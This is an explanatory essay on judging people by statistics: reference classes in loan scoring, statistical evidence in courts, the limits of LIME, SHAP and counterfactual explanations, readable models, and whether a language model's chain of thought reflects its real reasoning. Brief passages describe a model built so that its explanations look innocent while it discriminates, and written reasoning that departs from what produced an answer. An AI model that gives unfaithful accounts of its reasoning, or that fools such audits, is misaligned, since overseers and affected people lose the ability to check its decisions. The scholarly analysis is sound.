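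| income, address and occupation | 25 | 3 | 12% | lend |

Every row of this table is correct. Ana belongs to all four groups, yet the bank's decision changes from each row to the next. A group used in this way is called a reference class, and the difficulty of choosing one is the reference class problem. John Venn discussed the problem in the nineteenth century, and Hans Reichenbach named it.

Under Hempel's requirement, the bank should use the last row, because it is the most specific. Reichenbach recommended "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". Salmon observes that these two aims conflict, since narrower groups usually have less reliable statistics. Only three of the 25 borrowers in the last row defaulted. Four more defaults would have raised the rate to 28%, and the bank would have refused Ana. Even if the true risk for such people were 25%, a group of 25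 would have three or fewer defaults about one time in ten. A cautious bank might therefore prefer the figure based on 200 borrowers, while Ana could reasonably insist that the bank consider her occupation.

Salmon's own rule is to choose the broadest homogeneous group. To estimate whether a man will be alive in ten years, you would narrow "Americans" down to 42-year-old male steeplejacks with advanced lung cancer, because each step changes the survival rate. You would not separate those with even car number plates, because that would shrink the group without changing the rate. By this rule, the row of 200 cannot be right for Ana, because her occupation divides it into 25 people with a default rate of 12% and 175 with a rate of almost 34%.

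Salmon also proposed a measure of how mixed a group is. It is 0 for a homogeneous group, and 1 if half the members are certain to default and the other half are certain to repay. The calculation takes the gap between each member's rate and the overall rate, squares it, averages the squares and multiplies by four. If occupation is the only other thing that matters, the result for the 200 is

4 × [25 × (0.31 − 0.12)² + 175 × (0.31 − 0.337)²] ÷ 200 ≈ 0.02.

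The group is therefore almost uniform by Salmon's measure, and a bank that checked only that measure would be satisfied with the group. But the group's average is badly wrong for one member in eight, including Ana.

The rule does not always give a single answer. Salmon imagines an endless series of draws from an urn, in which red comes up on a quarter of the prime-numbered draws and three quarters of the even-numbered ones. The second draw belongs to both groups, and because two is the only even prime, no other draws can be used to work out a combined rate. If both groups are homogeneous, the second draw's probability of being red is a quarter or three quarters, depending on which group you place it in.

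### What more data can cure

A larger bank might have records of 2,500 people with Ana's income, address and occupation. If 300 of them had defaulted, the rate would still be 12%, but it would be much harder to dismiss as chance. More records make narrow groups usable, and more facts about each person help the bank find differences that matter. This is why a learned model that uses 50 facts can predict better than a clerk who uses two.

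Some of the problem remains however large the bank is. Each new fact about Ana puts her in a smaller group, and a complete description fits only her. She has no default rate because she has not had this loan before. The bank also cannot know whether the next fact would change its decision. For example, people with her income, address and occupation who changed employer this year might default 30% of the time.

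A deep network also involves this choice, because its training determines which resemblances between Ana and past borrowers count. Ana can at least complain that the bank's table leaves out her occupation, but she may not be able to find out whom a network has treated as similar to her. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (Wachter, 2022) describes groups that AI systems build from mouse movements, web traffic or the pixels of a picture. People in such a group would not know they belonged to it, and could not describe the group even if they knew.

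### What a calibrated score says about one person

The bank cannot show that Ana's score is right for her by replying that its model is well calibrated, because several well-calibrated models can give her different scores. A model that gave all the bank's borrowers a score of 20% would be well calibrated, because 20% of them defaulted. So would one that scored each borrower by the default rate for her income and address, and so would one that also took account of occupation. These three models would give Ana scores of 20%, 31% and 12% respectively.

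In debates about fairness, many writers say that if a model is well calibrated within each racial group, a given score "means the same thing" for everyone. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that this assumes an answer to the reference class problem. She imagines a program that gives a score of 8 to people who differ in race, age and sex, including Emily, a 20-year-old white woman. Among people with this score, the predicted outcome occurs for 80% of white people and 80% of 20-year-olds, but for 67.5% of women and 70% of 20-year-old white women. The program is perfectly calibrated by race and by age, but this does not settle what Emily's 8 means.

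Demanding calibration in every possible group would not help. If a program ever makes a mistake, it will be miscalibrated for the group made up of the people it was wrong about, so only a program that always predicted correctly could pass. Computer scientists have developed a compromise called multicalibration, which requires the scores to be right on average in each of a large collection of overlapping groups. Hu accepts that this can make predictions more accurate, but the program will still be wrong about some people, and nothing guarantees that the chosen collection includes the right group for each person.

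Hu also quotes the philosopher Alan Hájek, who thinks the prospects for a general theory of the right reference class are "dim". Calibration is still useful. If a bank's score of 31 corresponded to a 31% default rate for men and a 15% rate for women, the bank would have something to investigate. But a calibration certificate applies to the scores as a set, so the bank cannot present it to Ana as evidence that it has judged her correctly.

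### A stadium with 501 gatecrashers

Lawyers know a version of the problem in which nobody disputes the reference class. Suppose 1,000 people watch a show at a stadium, but 499 paid and 501 climbed over the fence. There are no ticket stubs or witnesses. The organiser picks a spectator at random and sues him for the price of a ticket. In a civil case, the organiser has to show only that his claim is more probable than not, and the probability that this man did not pay is 50.1%. Few people think the man should lose. If he should lose, the organiser could sue all 1,000 spectators on the same evidence and win every time, including against the 499 who paid.

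The unease remains even when the probability is much higher than 50.1%. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, Thomson (1986) imagines that two men who hate a third independently shoot at him with shotguns. Tice fires 95 pellets and Simonson fires five. A single pellet kills the victim, and nobody can tell whose it was. It is 95% probable that Tice killed him, but Thomson expects readers to feel uncomfortable about convicting Tice of murder on that basis, though both men are clearly guilty of attempted murder.

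Courts have not been consistent. In a Massachusetts case from 1945, a woman blamed a bus company for an accident because it held the only franchise for running a bus line on that street. The court thought the "mathematical chances" perhaps favoured her a little, but it required more than that. In 1980, a Michigan court held the rental company Hertz liable for damage by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo because Hertz owned 90% of such trucks.

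### Luck, buses and newspapers

In Thomson's main example, Mrs Smith breaks both legs when she swerves to avoid a taxi weaving across the road at night. She cannot see its colour. Red Cab owns 60% of the cabs in town that night and Green Cab owns the rest, so it is 60% probable that a Red Cab driver caused the accident.

Thomson thinks people find this evidence lacking because it has no causal connection to the accident. The fact that Red Cab owns most of the cabs neither caused the accident nor resulted from it. A witness who says the cab looked red would supply a causal connection, because the cab's being red would explain why it looked red to him. Evidence that Red Cab's party for its drivers that evening turned into a drunken brawl would supply another, because the party would help to explain the accident. So would the discovery that a drunk driver crashed a red cab four blocks further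 on, since his drunkenness would explain both crashes.

None of these kinds of evidence has to make the claim more probable than the statistics do, since a witness may be quite unreliable. Thomson argues that a jury relying on market share alone can be right only by luck. She compares it to someone who believes a friend will lose a lottery because the friend holds only five of the hundred tickets sold. The belief is reasonable and probably true, but he does not know that the friend will lose. Thomson thinks it is unjust to make someone pay on the basis of such luck, and that a jury should have reason to believe its evidence guarantees that its verdict is true.

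Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, draw a similar distinction without requiring a cause. They compare two pieces of evidence that a bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company: testimony from a witness who is right about 70% of the time, and the fact that the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. Courts accept the testimony and typically reject the market share, though the chance of a mistake is the same. The difference is that the witness would probably have said something else if the bus had belonged to another company, while the market share would have been the same.

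Enoch and colleagues call a belief sensitive when you probably would not have held it if it were false. Sensitivity explains why you can learn from a newspaper that your lottery ticket has lost, but not from the odds. If your ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have printed its number.

Enoch and colleagues then argue that courts should not care about knowledge for its own sake. They ask which criminal courts you would want your children to live under. In one system, courts convict only when they know that the defendant is guilty. In the other, courts rely on less respectable evidence but convict fewer innocent people. Enoch and colleagues would choose the more accurate system and think it would be fetishistic to choose the other.

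Their own reason for distrusting statistics is about incentives. The threat of liability gives a spectator no reason to buy a ticket if the court will hold him liable on the attendance figures whether or not he buys one. It does give him a reason if the court relies on a videotape of the fence.

Blome-Tillmann, in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law*, offers counterexamples to both diagnoses and argues that both imply, implausibly, that a court can never convict an innocent person without being at fault. If the evidence has to guarantee guilt, then a careful jury misled by an excellent forgery has broken the rule. Thomson seems to have a partial answer, because she asks only that the jury be sure enough, by the court's standard, that it has a guarantee. Philosophers also disagree about which kind of counterfactual matters. Enoch and Spectre (2019), in *Sensitivity,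 safety, and the law*, defend sensitivity against Michael Pardo, who prefers safety (roughly, that the finding could not easily have been wrong).

### A loan score as evidence

These accounts do not reject all learned models. Thomson accepts statistics as evidence when they point to a cause that operated in the particular case. In her example, a man says that an organisation refused him a job because of his race, and shows that the racial composition of its workforce differs widely from that of the local population. The figures are evidence that the organisation intends to discriminate, and this intention would explain both the figures and his rejection.

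By the same reasoning, some of the facts in a loan application are individual evidence about the applicant. If Ana's existing repayments take up most of her wages, they could cause her to default. If she missed payments on an earlier loan, the hardship or carelessness behind them might cause her to miss more. Her address usually has no causal connection to default, though it might if the only large employer in the district were about to close. A learned model can use all these facts together, and the bank can't tell from a score of 31% which of them produced it. To know whether it has individual evidence against Ana, the bank has to know what raised her score and why that predicts default.

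Sensitivity also depends on the inputs. If the model uses only income and address, Ana's score would have been the same even if she was going to repay, because 138 of the 200 borrowers in her group repaid and all of them would have had that score. If the model also uses ten years of her bill payments, her score would probably have been lower if she was going to repay, since people who repay loans tend to have better records. A network with detailed information about what people have done may therefore be more sensitive to the facts about them than a loan officer with a short table. This counts against Pereira's claim that learning from data can only match a person to a pattern in other people's cases.

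The incentive argument also favours some inputs over others. A model that counts missed payments gives Ana a reason to pay on time, while one that counts only her address gives her at most a reason to move. But she can respond to an incentive only if she knows about it. If the model is opaque, the bank's customers may go years without noticing that it rewards paying on time.

The analogy between loans and trials has limits. A jury that finds a man liable declares that he did something, and other people then act on this as a fact. The bank says only that there is a 31% chance that Ana will default, and refuses her the loan. Thomson's lottery example suggests that the bank's position is easier to defend, because someone may say that a friend will probably lose the lottery even when he may not say that he knows the friend will.

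The Robodebt demands fall on the other side of this line. The government told people that they had been overpaid. Its averaging method would have produced the same demand for a casual worker who owed nothing and a steadily paid worker with the same yearly income who did owe the money. Parole is harder to place. The board does not accuse the prisoner of a new offence, but it keeps him locked up because of what other people did after their release.

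### Whether all evidence is about groups

The argument so far depends on a contrast between statistical and individual evidence, which the legal scholar Frederick Schauer rejects. He argues that individual evidence also rests on generalisations, as reported in *People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022). We believe a witness who says the cab was red because people with normal eyesight usually recognise red in such light. Ross likewise notes that one could work out the chance that a particular witness is mistaken by comparing her with a reference class of witnesses. She could also belong to several of these classes, such as people over sixty, tired people and people who know the taxi companies well.

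Schauer is right that we cannot judge people without generalising. If "individual" evidence had to be free of statistics, there would be none. But Thomson had already answered a version of this objection. She accepts that our confidence in a causal claim may ultimately rest on statistics. Even if both pieces of evidence depend on generalisations, the witness's evidence supports a claim about what this cab looked like to this man, while the market share supports no claim about how this accident came about.

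Viganò and colleagues give a different answer. You can estimate how often a coin lands heads by tossing it a thousand times, or by tossing a thousand similar coins once each. Similarly, an insurer could set a driver's premium using a model trained only on her own past driving, or one trained on thousands of drivers of similar age and sex. They think the second method is morally worse because it makes her pay for how other people drive, and some people in interviews they cite had the same intuition. But they think benefits to others may outweigh this.

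The distinction is clear for coins but less helpful for people. A coin does not change between throws, but a driver may become more careful after a crash, and her old record then counts against her unfairly even though every entry in it is her own. Her record is also too short, since someone who has one accident every ten years would have to drive for most of her life before her own data gave a reliable rate. Viganò and colleagues acknowledge both difficulties and say they are why nearly all machine learning about people uses data from other people. Even an insurer that uses only her record has to assume that past driving is a guide to future driving, which it can learn only from drivers in general.

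A more useful version of the distinction concerns what the model considers when it scores someone. Ana's bank has to learn from other borrowers how much a missed payment matters, but if Ana missed a payment, that is something she did.

### Treating Ana as an individual

People who object to being judged by statistics often say they want to be treated as individuals. Philosophers understand this demand in at least two ways, which Viganò and colleagues summarise. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen takes it to mean judging someone accurately by using all the relevant information that is reasonably available. Benjamin Eidelson takes it to mean treating someone as a person who has partly shaped her life through her own choices.

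Lippert-Rasmussen's version allows the use of statistics. If the bank knows Ana's occupation but refuses her a loan based on the 31% figure, it fails to treat her as an individual because it ignores relevant information it already had. If it considers her occupation and lends to her based on the 12% figure, it treats her as an individual, even though 12% is also a fact about a group. A network with hundreds of relevant inputs might therefore meet this demand better than a loan officer, as long as its predictions are good.

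Eidelson's version is harder for a program to satisfy. Suppose Ana's income is low because she left a better-paid job to care for her father, and she has since paid every bill on time by giving up her car. A model's data may include only her low income and lack of a car. The model might predict her repayments correctly from these facts without giving any weight to the choices behind them. Accuracy alone therefore does not meet Eidelson's demand, but a model that used her payment history would partly meet it.

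Both philosophers make an exception to the demand when information about a person is missing or too expensive to collect, and allow decision-makers to rely on figures about others. Viganò and colleagues also cite Sarah Moss's example of an emergency doctor, who should use statistics about a patient's race if doing so makes the patient more likely to survive. The doctor and the patient want the same thing, but the bank and Ana do not, so the bank cannot defend its use of group figures by saying that it is for her own good.

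Moss proposes a rule that fits such conflicts better. When we form a belief about someone, we should consider whether they might be an exception to the statistics. The computer scientists Sarah Cen and Manish Raghavan develop a similar idea, which they call a right to be an exception to a data-driven rule. This right requires the decision-maker to take care, in proportion to the harm at stake, to rule out the possibility that the rule does not suit the person, but it does not guarantee a favourable decision. Taking such care involves asking how closely the rule is fitted to individuals, how uncertain its result is, and how much damage a mistake would do.

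For a film recommendation, a glance at the rule's overall accuracy would be enough. A parole board should look much harder, because a prisoner it wrongly refuses may spend years longer in prison. Ana's loan falls between the two. The bank could easily check whether any fact in its files would take her across the cut-off, and it would find that her occupation does. But it cannot find an exception that depends on something it never recorded, such as a job offer she received last week. Somebody has to ask her, and she is unlikely to mention the offer unless she knows that the bank is worried about her income.

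## Do explanations extracted from a model describe what it did?

If the bank uses a deep network, its staff may not know that Ana's income counted against her, so they would have no reason to ask about a job offer. Engineers can try to find out by running a separate method on the finished model, which produces what computer scientists call a post-hoc explanation. This explanation helps Ana only if it is faithful, meaning it correctly describes the process that produced her score.

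Not every opaque system needs a post-hoc explanation method. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) distinguishes three levels of opacity. Under shallow opacity, the affected person does not know how a system reached its output, but the institution could find out and tell her. Under standard opacity, the experts don't know either, which is the usual situation with neural networks. Under deep opacity, the experts could not find out even with their best efforts. COMPAS seems to be shallowly opaque. According to *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), its documentation suggests that people could follow the calculation if the company published it. Post-hoc methods are meant for standard opacity, where there is nothing readable to publish.

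### A simple formula for applicants like Ana

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a method called LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. The idea is that a model may be too complicated to describe as a whole and still behave simply around one case, much as a small patch of a hillside looks flat. LIME works on any model because it uses only inputs and outputs. For Ana, it would go like this:

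1. The computer makes up several thousand applicants by randomly changing some of the facts in her application.
2. It runs the bank's model on each of them and records the scores.
3. It gives each invented applicant a weight, which is larger the more she resembles Ana.
4. It picks a handful of facts and fits a simple formula that reproduces the scores as well as possible from those facts alone.

Finally, the computer fits the simple formula by minimising the sum of π(z)[f(z) − g(z)]² over the invented applicants, where f(z) is the model's score for applicant z, g(z) is the formula's score, and π(z) is the applicant's weight. The bank could then tell Ana that income, existing debts and years in the job mattered most, in that order.

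Extracted explanations can reveal flaws that an accuracy test misses. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that distinguished online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and was right 94% of the time. Using LIME, they found that the program relied on words such as "Posting", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

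But LIME's explanation depends on which applicants count as close to Ana. Suppose the bank's network gives her the same score for any income within €1,000 of hers, but a score ten points lower if she earns €2,000 more. If only applicants within €1,000 get any weight, the explanation will show that income has no effect. If applicants further from her also count, it may show income as the most important factor. Each formula describes the network correctly over its own range, but Ana would receive only one.

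The invented applicants are also a random sample, so a second run can give a somewhat different result. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this source of uncertainty among others. And if the model is strongly nonlinear even for applicants very similar to Ana, no simple formula will fit. Ribeiro and colleagues admit this and suggest reporting a measure of how well the formula fits alongside the explanation.

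### Dividing eleven points between income and address

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, instead explains the difference between a person's score and the average. Ana's score is 31% and the average is 20%, so SHAP divides the difference of 11 percentage points among the facts about her. It uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members.

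Suppose the bank's model uses only income and address. SHAP uses the average score the model would give if it had only some of these facts. These averages come from the model's scores, not from the default rates in the bank's records. The average is 20% with neither fact, 26% with income alone, 22% with address alone, and 31% with both. The amount a fact adds to the score depends on which fact comes first, so SHAP averages that amount over every possible order.

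| Order | Income adds | Address adds |
|---|---|---|
| income, then address | 26 − 20 = 6 | 31 − 26 = 5 |
| address, then income | 31 − 22 = 9 | 22 − 20 = 2 |
| average | 7.5 | 3.5 |

Income therefore accounts for 7.5 points and address for 3.5, which add up to 11. For n facts, the share of fact i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

Here v(S) is the average score when the model has only the facts in the set S, and the sum covers every set that leaves out i. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the facts in S come before i. With 50 facts there are more than a thousand trillion sets, so the software has to estimate the result.

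Lundberg and Lee prove that no other way of adding up contributions meets three conditions: the shares must add up to the score, a missing fact must get no share, and a fact's share must not fall if the model changes so that the fact contributes more. The proof does not establish a single correct answer for Ana, because it takes the figures v(S) as given and there is more than one way to calculate them.

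To score Ana on her address alone, the computer has to replace her income with something else. It could use the incomes of borrowers in general, or the incomes of people who live where she lives. The first method might give the 22% above. If her district is poor, the second treats her address as a sign of low income, and the figure might be 27%. If, for simplicity, the figure for income alone stays at 26%, income now adds 6 points when it comes first and 4 when it comes second, an average of 5. Address adds 7 or 5, an average of 6. The main reason given for Ana's high score has changed from her income to her address, although the network and the score are the same.

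Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the second way, but to make the calculation easier they suggest assuming that the facts are independent of one another, which leads to the first. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that each method has its uses. They call the first "true to the model" because it credits only facts the model uses, and the second "true to the data" because it reflects how facts go together in real people. In one of their tests, a model that predicted deaths from four facts did not use body mass index, but the second method still gave body mass index some of the credit because it is correlated with facts such as waist size.

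Chen and colleagues recommend the first method for explaining a refusal to a loan applicant. They trained a simple model on loans from the website LendingClub, used each method to rank the facts about each applicant, and set the top-ranked facts to average values one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the first method's ranking.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious flaws in both methods. The first uses made-up cases that could hardly exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job, and the network learned nothing about such people from its data. The second requires another model of how the facts are related. It can also give credit to a fact the network never sees, which can be useful if, say, a bank has removed race from its data and the network is using address as a substitute.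 The choice between the two methods was still controversial in 2026, according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026). A bank that gives Ana SHAP figures should at least say which method it used.

### The smallest change that would reverse the decision

A counterfactual explanation gives a change in the facts that would have changed the decision, but not how much each fact contributed. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who learns that the bank refused her a loan because she earns £30,000 and would have lent to her if she had earned £45,000.

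To find such a statement, the computer starts from the applicant's real data x and searches for altered data x′ that minimise

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first part measures how far the new score f(x′) is from the target y′, such as a score just below the bank's limit. The second part measures how much the altered applicant differs from the real one. The computer increases λ until the score is close enough to the target. For the second part, Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing the change in each fact by how much that fact typically varies from person to person and adding up the results. This tends to produce answers that change only one or two facts.

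The choice of distance can greatly change the explanation. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance test result. One student, with a grade average of 3.1 and a test result of 39, had a predicted score slightly above the mean. They asked what would have given this student exactly the mean score. With an ordinary squared distance, the answer was a grade average of 1.5 and a test result of 38.4. With the distance they recommended, it was a test result of 34 and the same grade average. For another student, the ordinary distance produced a grade average of −1.6.

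Counterfactuals have an advantage over LIME and SHAP because the bank can check them by putting the altered application through the model. If the decision changes, the counterfactual is true of the model. This partly answers Taylor's worry that nobody may be able to identify the facts that made the difference.

A true counterfactual can leave out most of the factors behind a prediction. For the Black students in the example, the counterfactuals included being white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. For the first two white students, they included only test results, although the same network had scored them. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that a counterfactual that leaves out race is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

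The statement also assumes that everything else stays the same. Suppose the bank tells Ana that she would have got the loan with €3,000 more income. She finds a better-paid job and applies again, but her years in the job have dropped from six to zero, and her score goes up. The bank told her the truth about its model, but she could not change her income in the way the model treats it. (Whether counterfactuals help people to contest a decision is a separate question.)

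### Three models with the same attribution

Ana cannot use the SHAP figures in the same way. Income added 7.5 points to her risk, but it does not follow that earning more would reduce it, as Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) show in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*.

Suppose the bank scores people's risk on income alone, Ana's score is 31% and the average is 20%. SHAP must then attribute the whole 11-point difference to income. It would do so whether the model's risk score fell steadily as income rose above Ana's, stayed at 31% until her income doubled, or rose at first, as long as the average was still 20%. Ana therefore can't tell from the 11 points whether a pay rise would lower her score, leave it unchanged or raise it.

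Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the gap between the score and the average. It is linear if, when the facts don't interact, each gets the share it would get on its own. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, a popular method for neural networks. The theorem covers any kind of model flexible enough to take many different shapes, including ordinary neural networks. For such models, no rule for reading these attributions can be guaranteed to beat guessing about what happens when a fact changes slightly. If a rule is guaranteed to be right at least 80% of the time when a pay rise would help, its guaranteed accuracy when a pay rise would not help is at most 20%.

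This result covers the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on real networks. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used the attributions to predict what would happen when they changed an input, and then changed it. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME and some other local methods did much better on some of the tables, but not on images.

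The theorem does not apply to linear models, in which each fact always has the same effect. This probably explains why Chen and colleagues got good results on LendingClub's loans, since they used logistic regression, which is linear until a final step turns the total into a probability. SHAP is therefore most reliable for linear models, which are also the easiest to understand without it.

The theorem also does not show that SHAP's arithmetic is wrong. The figure of 7.5 points helps explain why Ana's score differs from the average, and people go wrong when they treat it as advice. For advice, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times on altered inputs. Checking ten features at once with high reliability took about 20,000 runs in their example, but the bank could test 20 different incomes for Ana in a moment.

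*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attribution to single facts can fail even for very simple models if a group of facts is correlated. It suggests giving credit to whole groups instead. In Ana's case, income and address together get 11 points, however the bank calculates the figure for address alone. The group score is more reliable but less informative, because Ana still does not know whether her address alone hurt her.

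### Methods that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 said they almost always ran several explanation methods and compared the results, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a loan refusal where one method counted a bankruptcy as a factor for refusal and another counted it as a factor against refusal.

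Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods on four datasets. One dataset contained seven facts about each of 4,937 American defendants. In ten of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked these facts in roughly opposite orders for several defendants. The methods disagreed more about German loan applicants, who had 20 facts each, and still more about news articles. They also disagreed at least as much when explaining neural networks as when explaining logistic regression.

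LIME estimates how the score changes near Ana, while SHAP compares her with the average, so we should expect them to disagree sometimes, even when neither is wrong. But the data scientists did not usually choose a method for the question it answers. In a separate survey, 14 people said they encountered such disagreements at work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, such as choosing the most recently published method, five had no way of deciding, and only two tried to measure which explanation was more faithful. The sample is small, but it does not suggest that the profession had a standard way to resolve these disagreements in 2022.

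*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. That would spare data scientists some confusion, but methods that agree can all be wrong.

A bank with something to hide could pick the explanation that looks best. It could also build a discriminatory model for which LIME and SHAP produce innocent-looking explanations, which Slack and colleagues showed is possible in work that Krishna and colleagues cite. An inspector who sees only the bank's explanations could therefore miss the discrimination, so she would need to test the model itself.

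### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin thinks that when the stakes are high, people should use models they can read instead of trying to explain black boxes. She writes that explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. This is slightly too strong, since a counterfactual can be completely true of the model, though only because it covers so little. A short account of the whole model will be wrong in some cases.

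She also argues that an explanation can match every output of a model without describing how the model produced it. Suppose a program predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, which are both correlated with race in American data. Someone could build a second model that uses race and makes nearly the same predictions. Anyone who took the second model as an explanation of the program would wrongly conclude that it predicts rearrest for some people because they are Black. Rudin believes that ProPublica made roughly this mistake when it fitted a simple formula containing race to COMPAS's scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

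COMPAS also provides her best-known example. It uses more than 130 facts about a defendant. An algorithm called CORELS, which searches for short lists of rules, produced this alternative from records in Broward County, Florida:

```
IF       aged 18–20 and male            → arrest within two years
ELSE IF  aged 21–23 with 2–3 offences   → arrest within two years
ELSE IF  more than 3 offences           → arrest within two years
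ELSE                                    → no arrest
```

COMPAS and the short list had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions on the Broward County data. The short list is also less prone to data-entry errors. If a clerk makes a mistake in 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake. A judge can also see from the list that it ignores how serious the present crime is. COMPAS ignores this too, but Rudin suspects that many judges do not know it.

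The comparison is a good reason not to pay for COMPAS, but it is weaker evidence about deep learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin adds that standard machine learning methods do no better than readable ones at predicting rearrest. She also describes a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, where the accuracy of different algorithms on the same data varied by at most 1%. Her team gained much more by reading its models and correcting the data errors it noticed.

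Readable models take more work to build. CORELS searches for the list of rules with the lowest total of the error rate plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, it adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard, though CORELS solved the Broward County case in under a minute. Companies also have less to sell if anyone can copy the model onto a card. Rudin therefore suggests a legal ban on black boxes for certain serious decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the proposal with the burden of proof on whoever uses the black box. A weaker rule would only require companies to report how accurate a readable model would be.

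### What readability costs in accuracy

Recent tests suggest that the accuracy lost by using a readable model varies greatly between problems. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, compared several models that people can in principle read. These additive models give points for each fact or pair of facts and add up the points. The table shows two of the six problems. For bicycle hire, the figure is the typical error in the predicted number of bicycles, so lower is better. For diabetes, it is the chance that the model ranks a random person with the disease above a random person without it, so higher is better.

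| Type of model | Bicycle hire | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| fixed number of points per unit of each fact | 142 | 0.825 |
| a free-form curve for each fact | 100 | 0.829 |
| 15 simple maps, each for a pair of facts | 66 | 0.824 |
| free-form curves and maps for pairs of facts | 49 | 0.831 |

For diabetes, a hospital would lose almost no accuracy by using the simplest model. For bicycles, the simplest model's error is nearly three times as large as the most complex one's, probably because the effect of factors such as the time of day differs between working days and weekends. A bank would have to try both kinds of model on its loans to find out which case they resemble.

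*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Additive models remain competitive with neural networks on data in tables, particularly small ones, but do worse where many facts interact. Even deep networks usually perform worse on tables than large collections of decision trees. A bank that scores Ana from 50 facts with a deep network may therefore be giving up readability without gaining any accuracy. This is less likely for images, where Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains, though she thinks some parts of these networks can be made readable.

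People can't always read an additive model. Koike complains that free-form curves are often too jagged to check against what experts know, so his model, BAM, uses simple maps with a single peak or valley. A version with three maps predicts whether passengers survived the sinking of the Titanic. For one passenger, it starts from −0.010 and adds 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097, which comes to about −1.92, or a 13% chance of survival. Readers can see without SHAP that almost all of this total comes from the second map, and the explanation is faithful because the model calculates its prediction from this sum.

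Other researchers want to keep the neural network and make its internal workings readable. *XNNTab* (2025) does this for data in tables with a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that re-expresses activity inside the main one as a combination of many components, only a few of which are active at a time. The hope is that each component will correspond to something a person can name, such as being young and having little savings. XNNTab was more accurate than other readable models on nearly all its datasets, and it equalled the black boxes on some and fell slightly behind on others. This is promising for loans, but people still have to name the components, and a name may fit most of the cases in which a component is active without fitting Ana's. (Language models can also write explanations of their own answers, which raises different problems.)

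### Why the score should decide

Suppose the bank switches to a readable model and can show Ana that her address really did add 3.5 points to her risk. She still would not know whether that justifies the refusal, as with the rule against applicants from the north district. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive, which *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* discusses, requires lenders to use relevant information about a person's income, expenses and other economic circumstances, and only as much as is necessary and proportionate. Whether an address meets that standard is a question about lending and fairness. *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents a readable model for uses such as credit screening, warns that the model's rules may reflect bias or faulty measurement in the data.

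The list for Broward County does not justify its predictions either. A 19-year-old man with no criminal record can see exactly why it predicts his arrest, and that the prediction will change when he turns 21. But a judge who keeps him in jail because of that prediction still has to explain why the arrests of other young men are a good enough reason to do so.

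## Are a language model's stated reasons its real reasons?

A recent language model, which is a deep network trained to continue text, could draft the judge's explanation in seconds. It could read a prisoner's file, mention his apprenticeship, compare a supervised hostel with his old street, and describe what might have happened if the board had released him a year ago. Pereira's claim that deep learning cannot reason about alternatives therefore no longer holds for what these systems write. It remains open whether the reasons they write are the ones that produced the decision.

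Suppose Ana's bank has a language model read her loan application, decide on it and write to her. Ana reads in the letter that her existing repayments take up too much of her wages, and that she would have got the loan if she owed €4,000 less. She can check the claim about her wages against her bank statements. They can't confirm the claim about the €4,000, which is a prediction of what the model would have decided about a slightly different application. A model can explain very well how debt strains a household and still be wrong about what it would have decided.

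### Reasoning written before the answer

A language model produces text one word or word fragment at a time. At each step it calculates how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far, then picks one and adds it. Models solve hard problems more often if they write out intermediate steps before the answer. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose short sides are 5 and 12 centimetres. The model uses Pythagoras's theorem to find the third side and writes "13". It can then use that number when it adds the three sides to get 30.

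Unlike an explanation from LIME or SHAP, a language model's written reasoning can be part of the process that produces its answer. It may not be the whole process, because the model also takes in the original question at every step, and something in the question can affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which a model miscalculates the third side of a triangle as 16, then later adds 13 instead without correcting the earlier step. The final answer is right, but it doesn't follow from the written steps.

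Barez and colleagues consider written reasoning faithful only if it covers every factor that mattered, though it need not list every calculation. They also want reasoning to be sound, meaning logically correct and in line with any relevant rules, but they concede that faithfulness does not strictly require this. A faithful account of a model's bad reasoning will include its errors.

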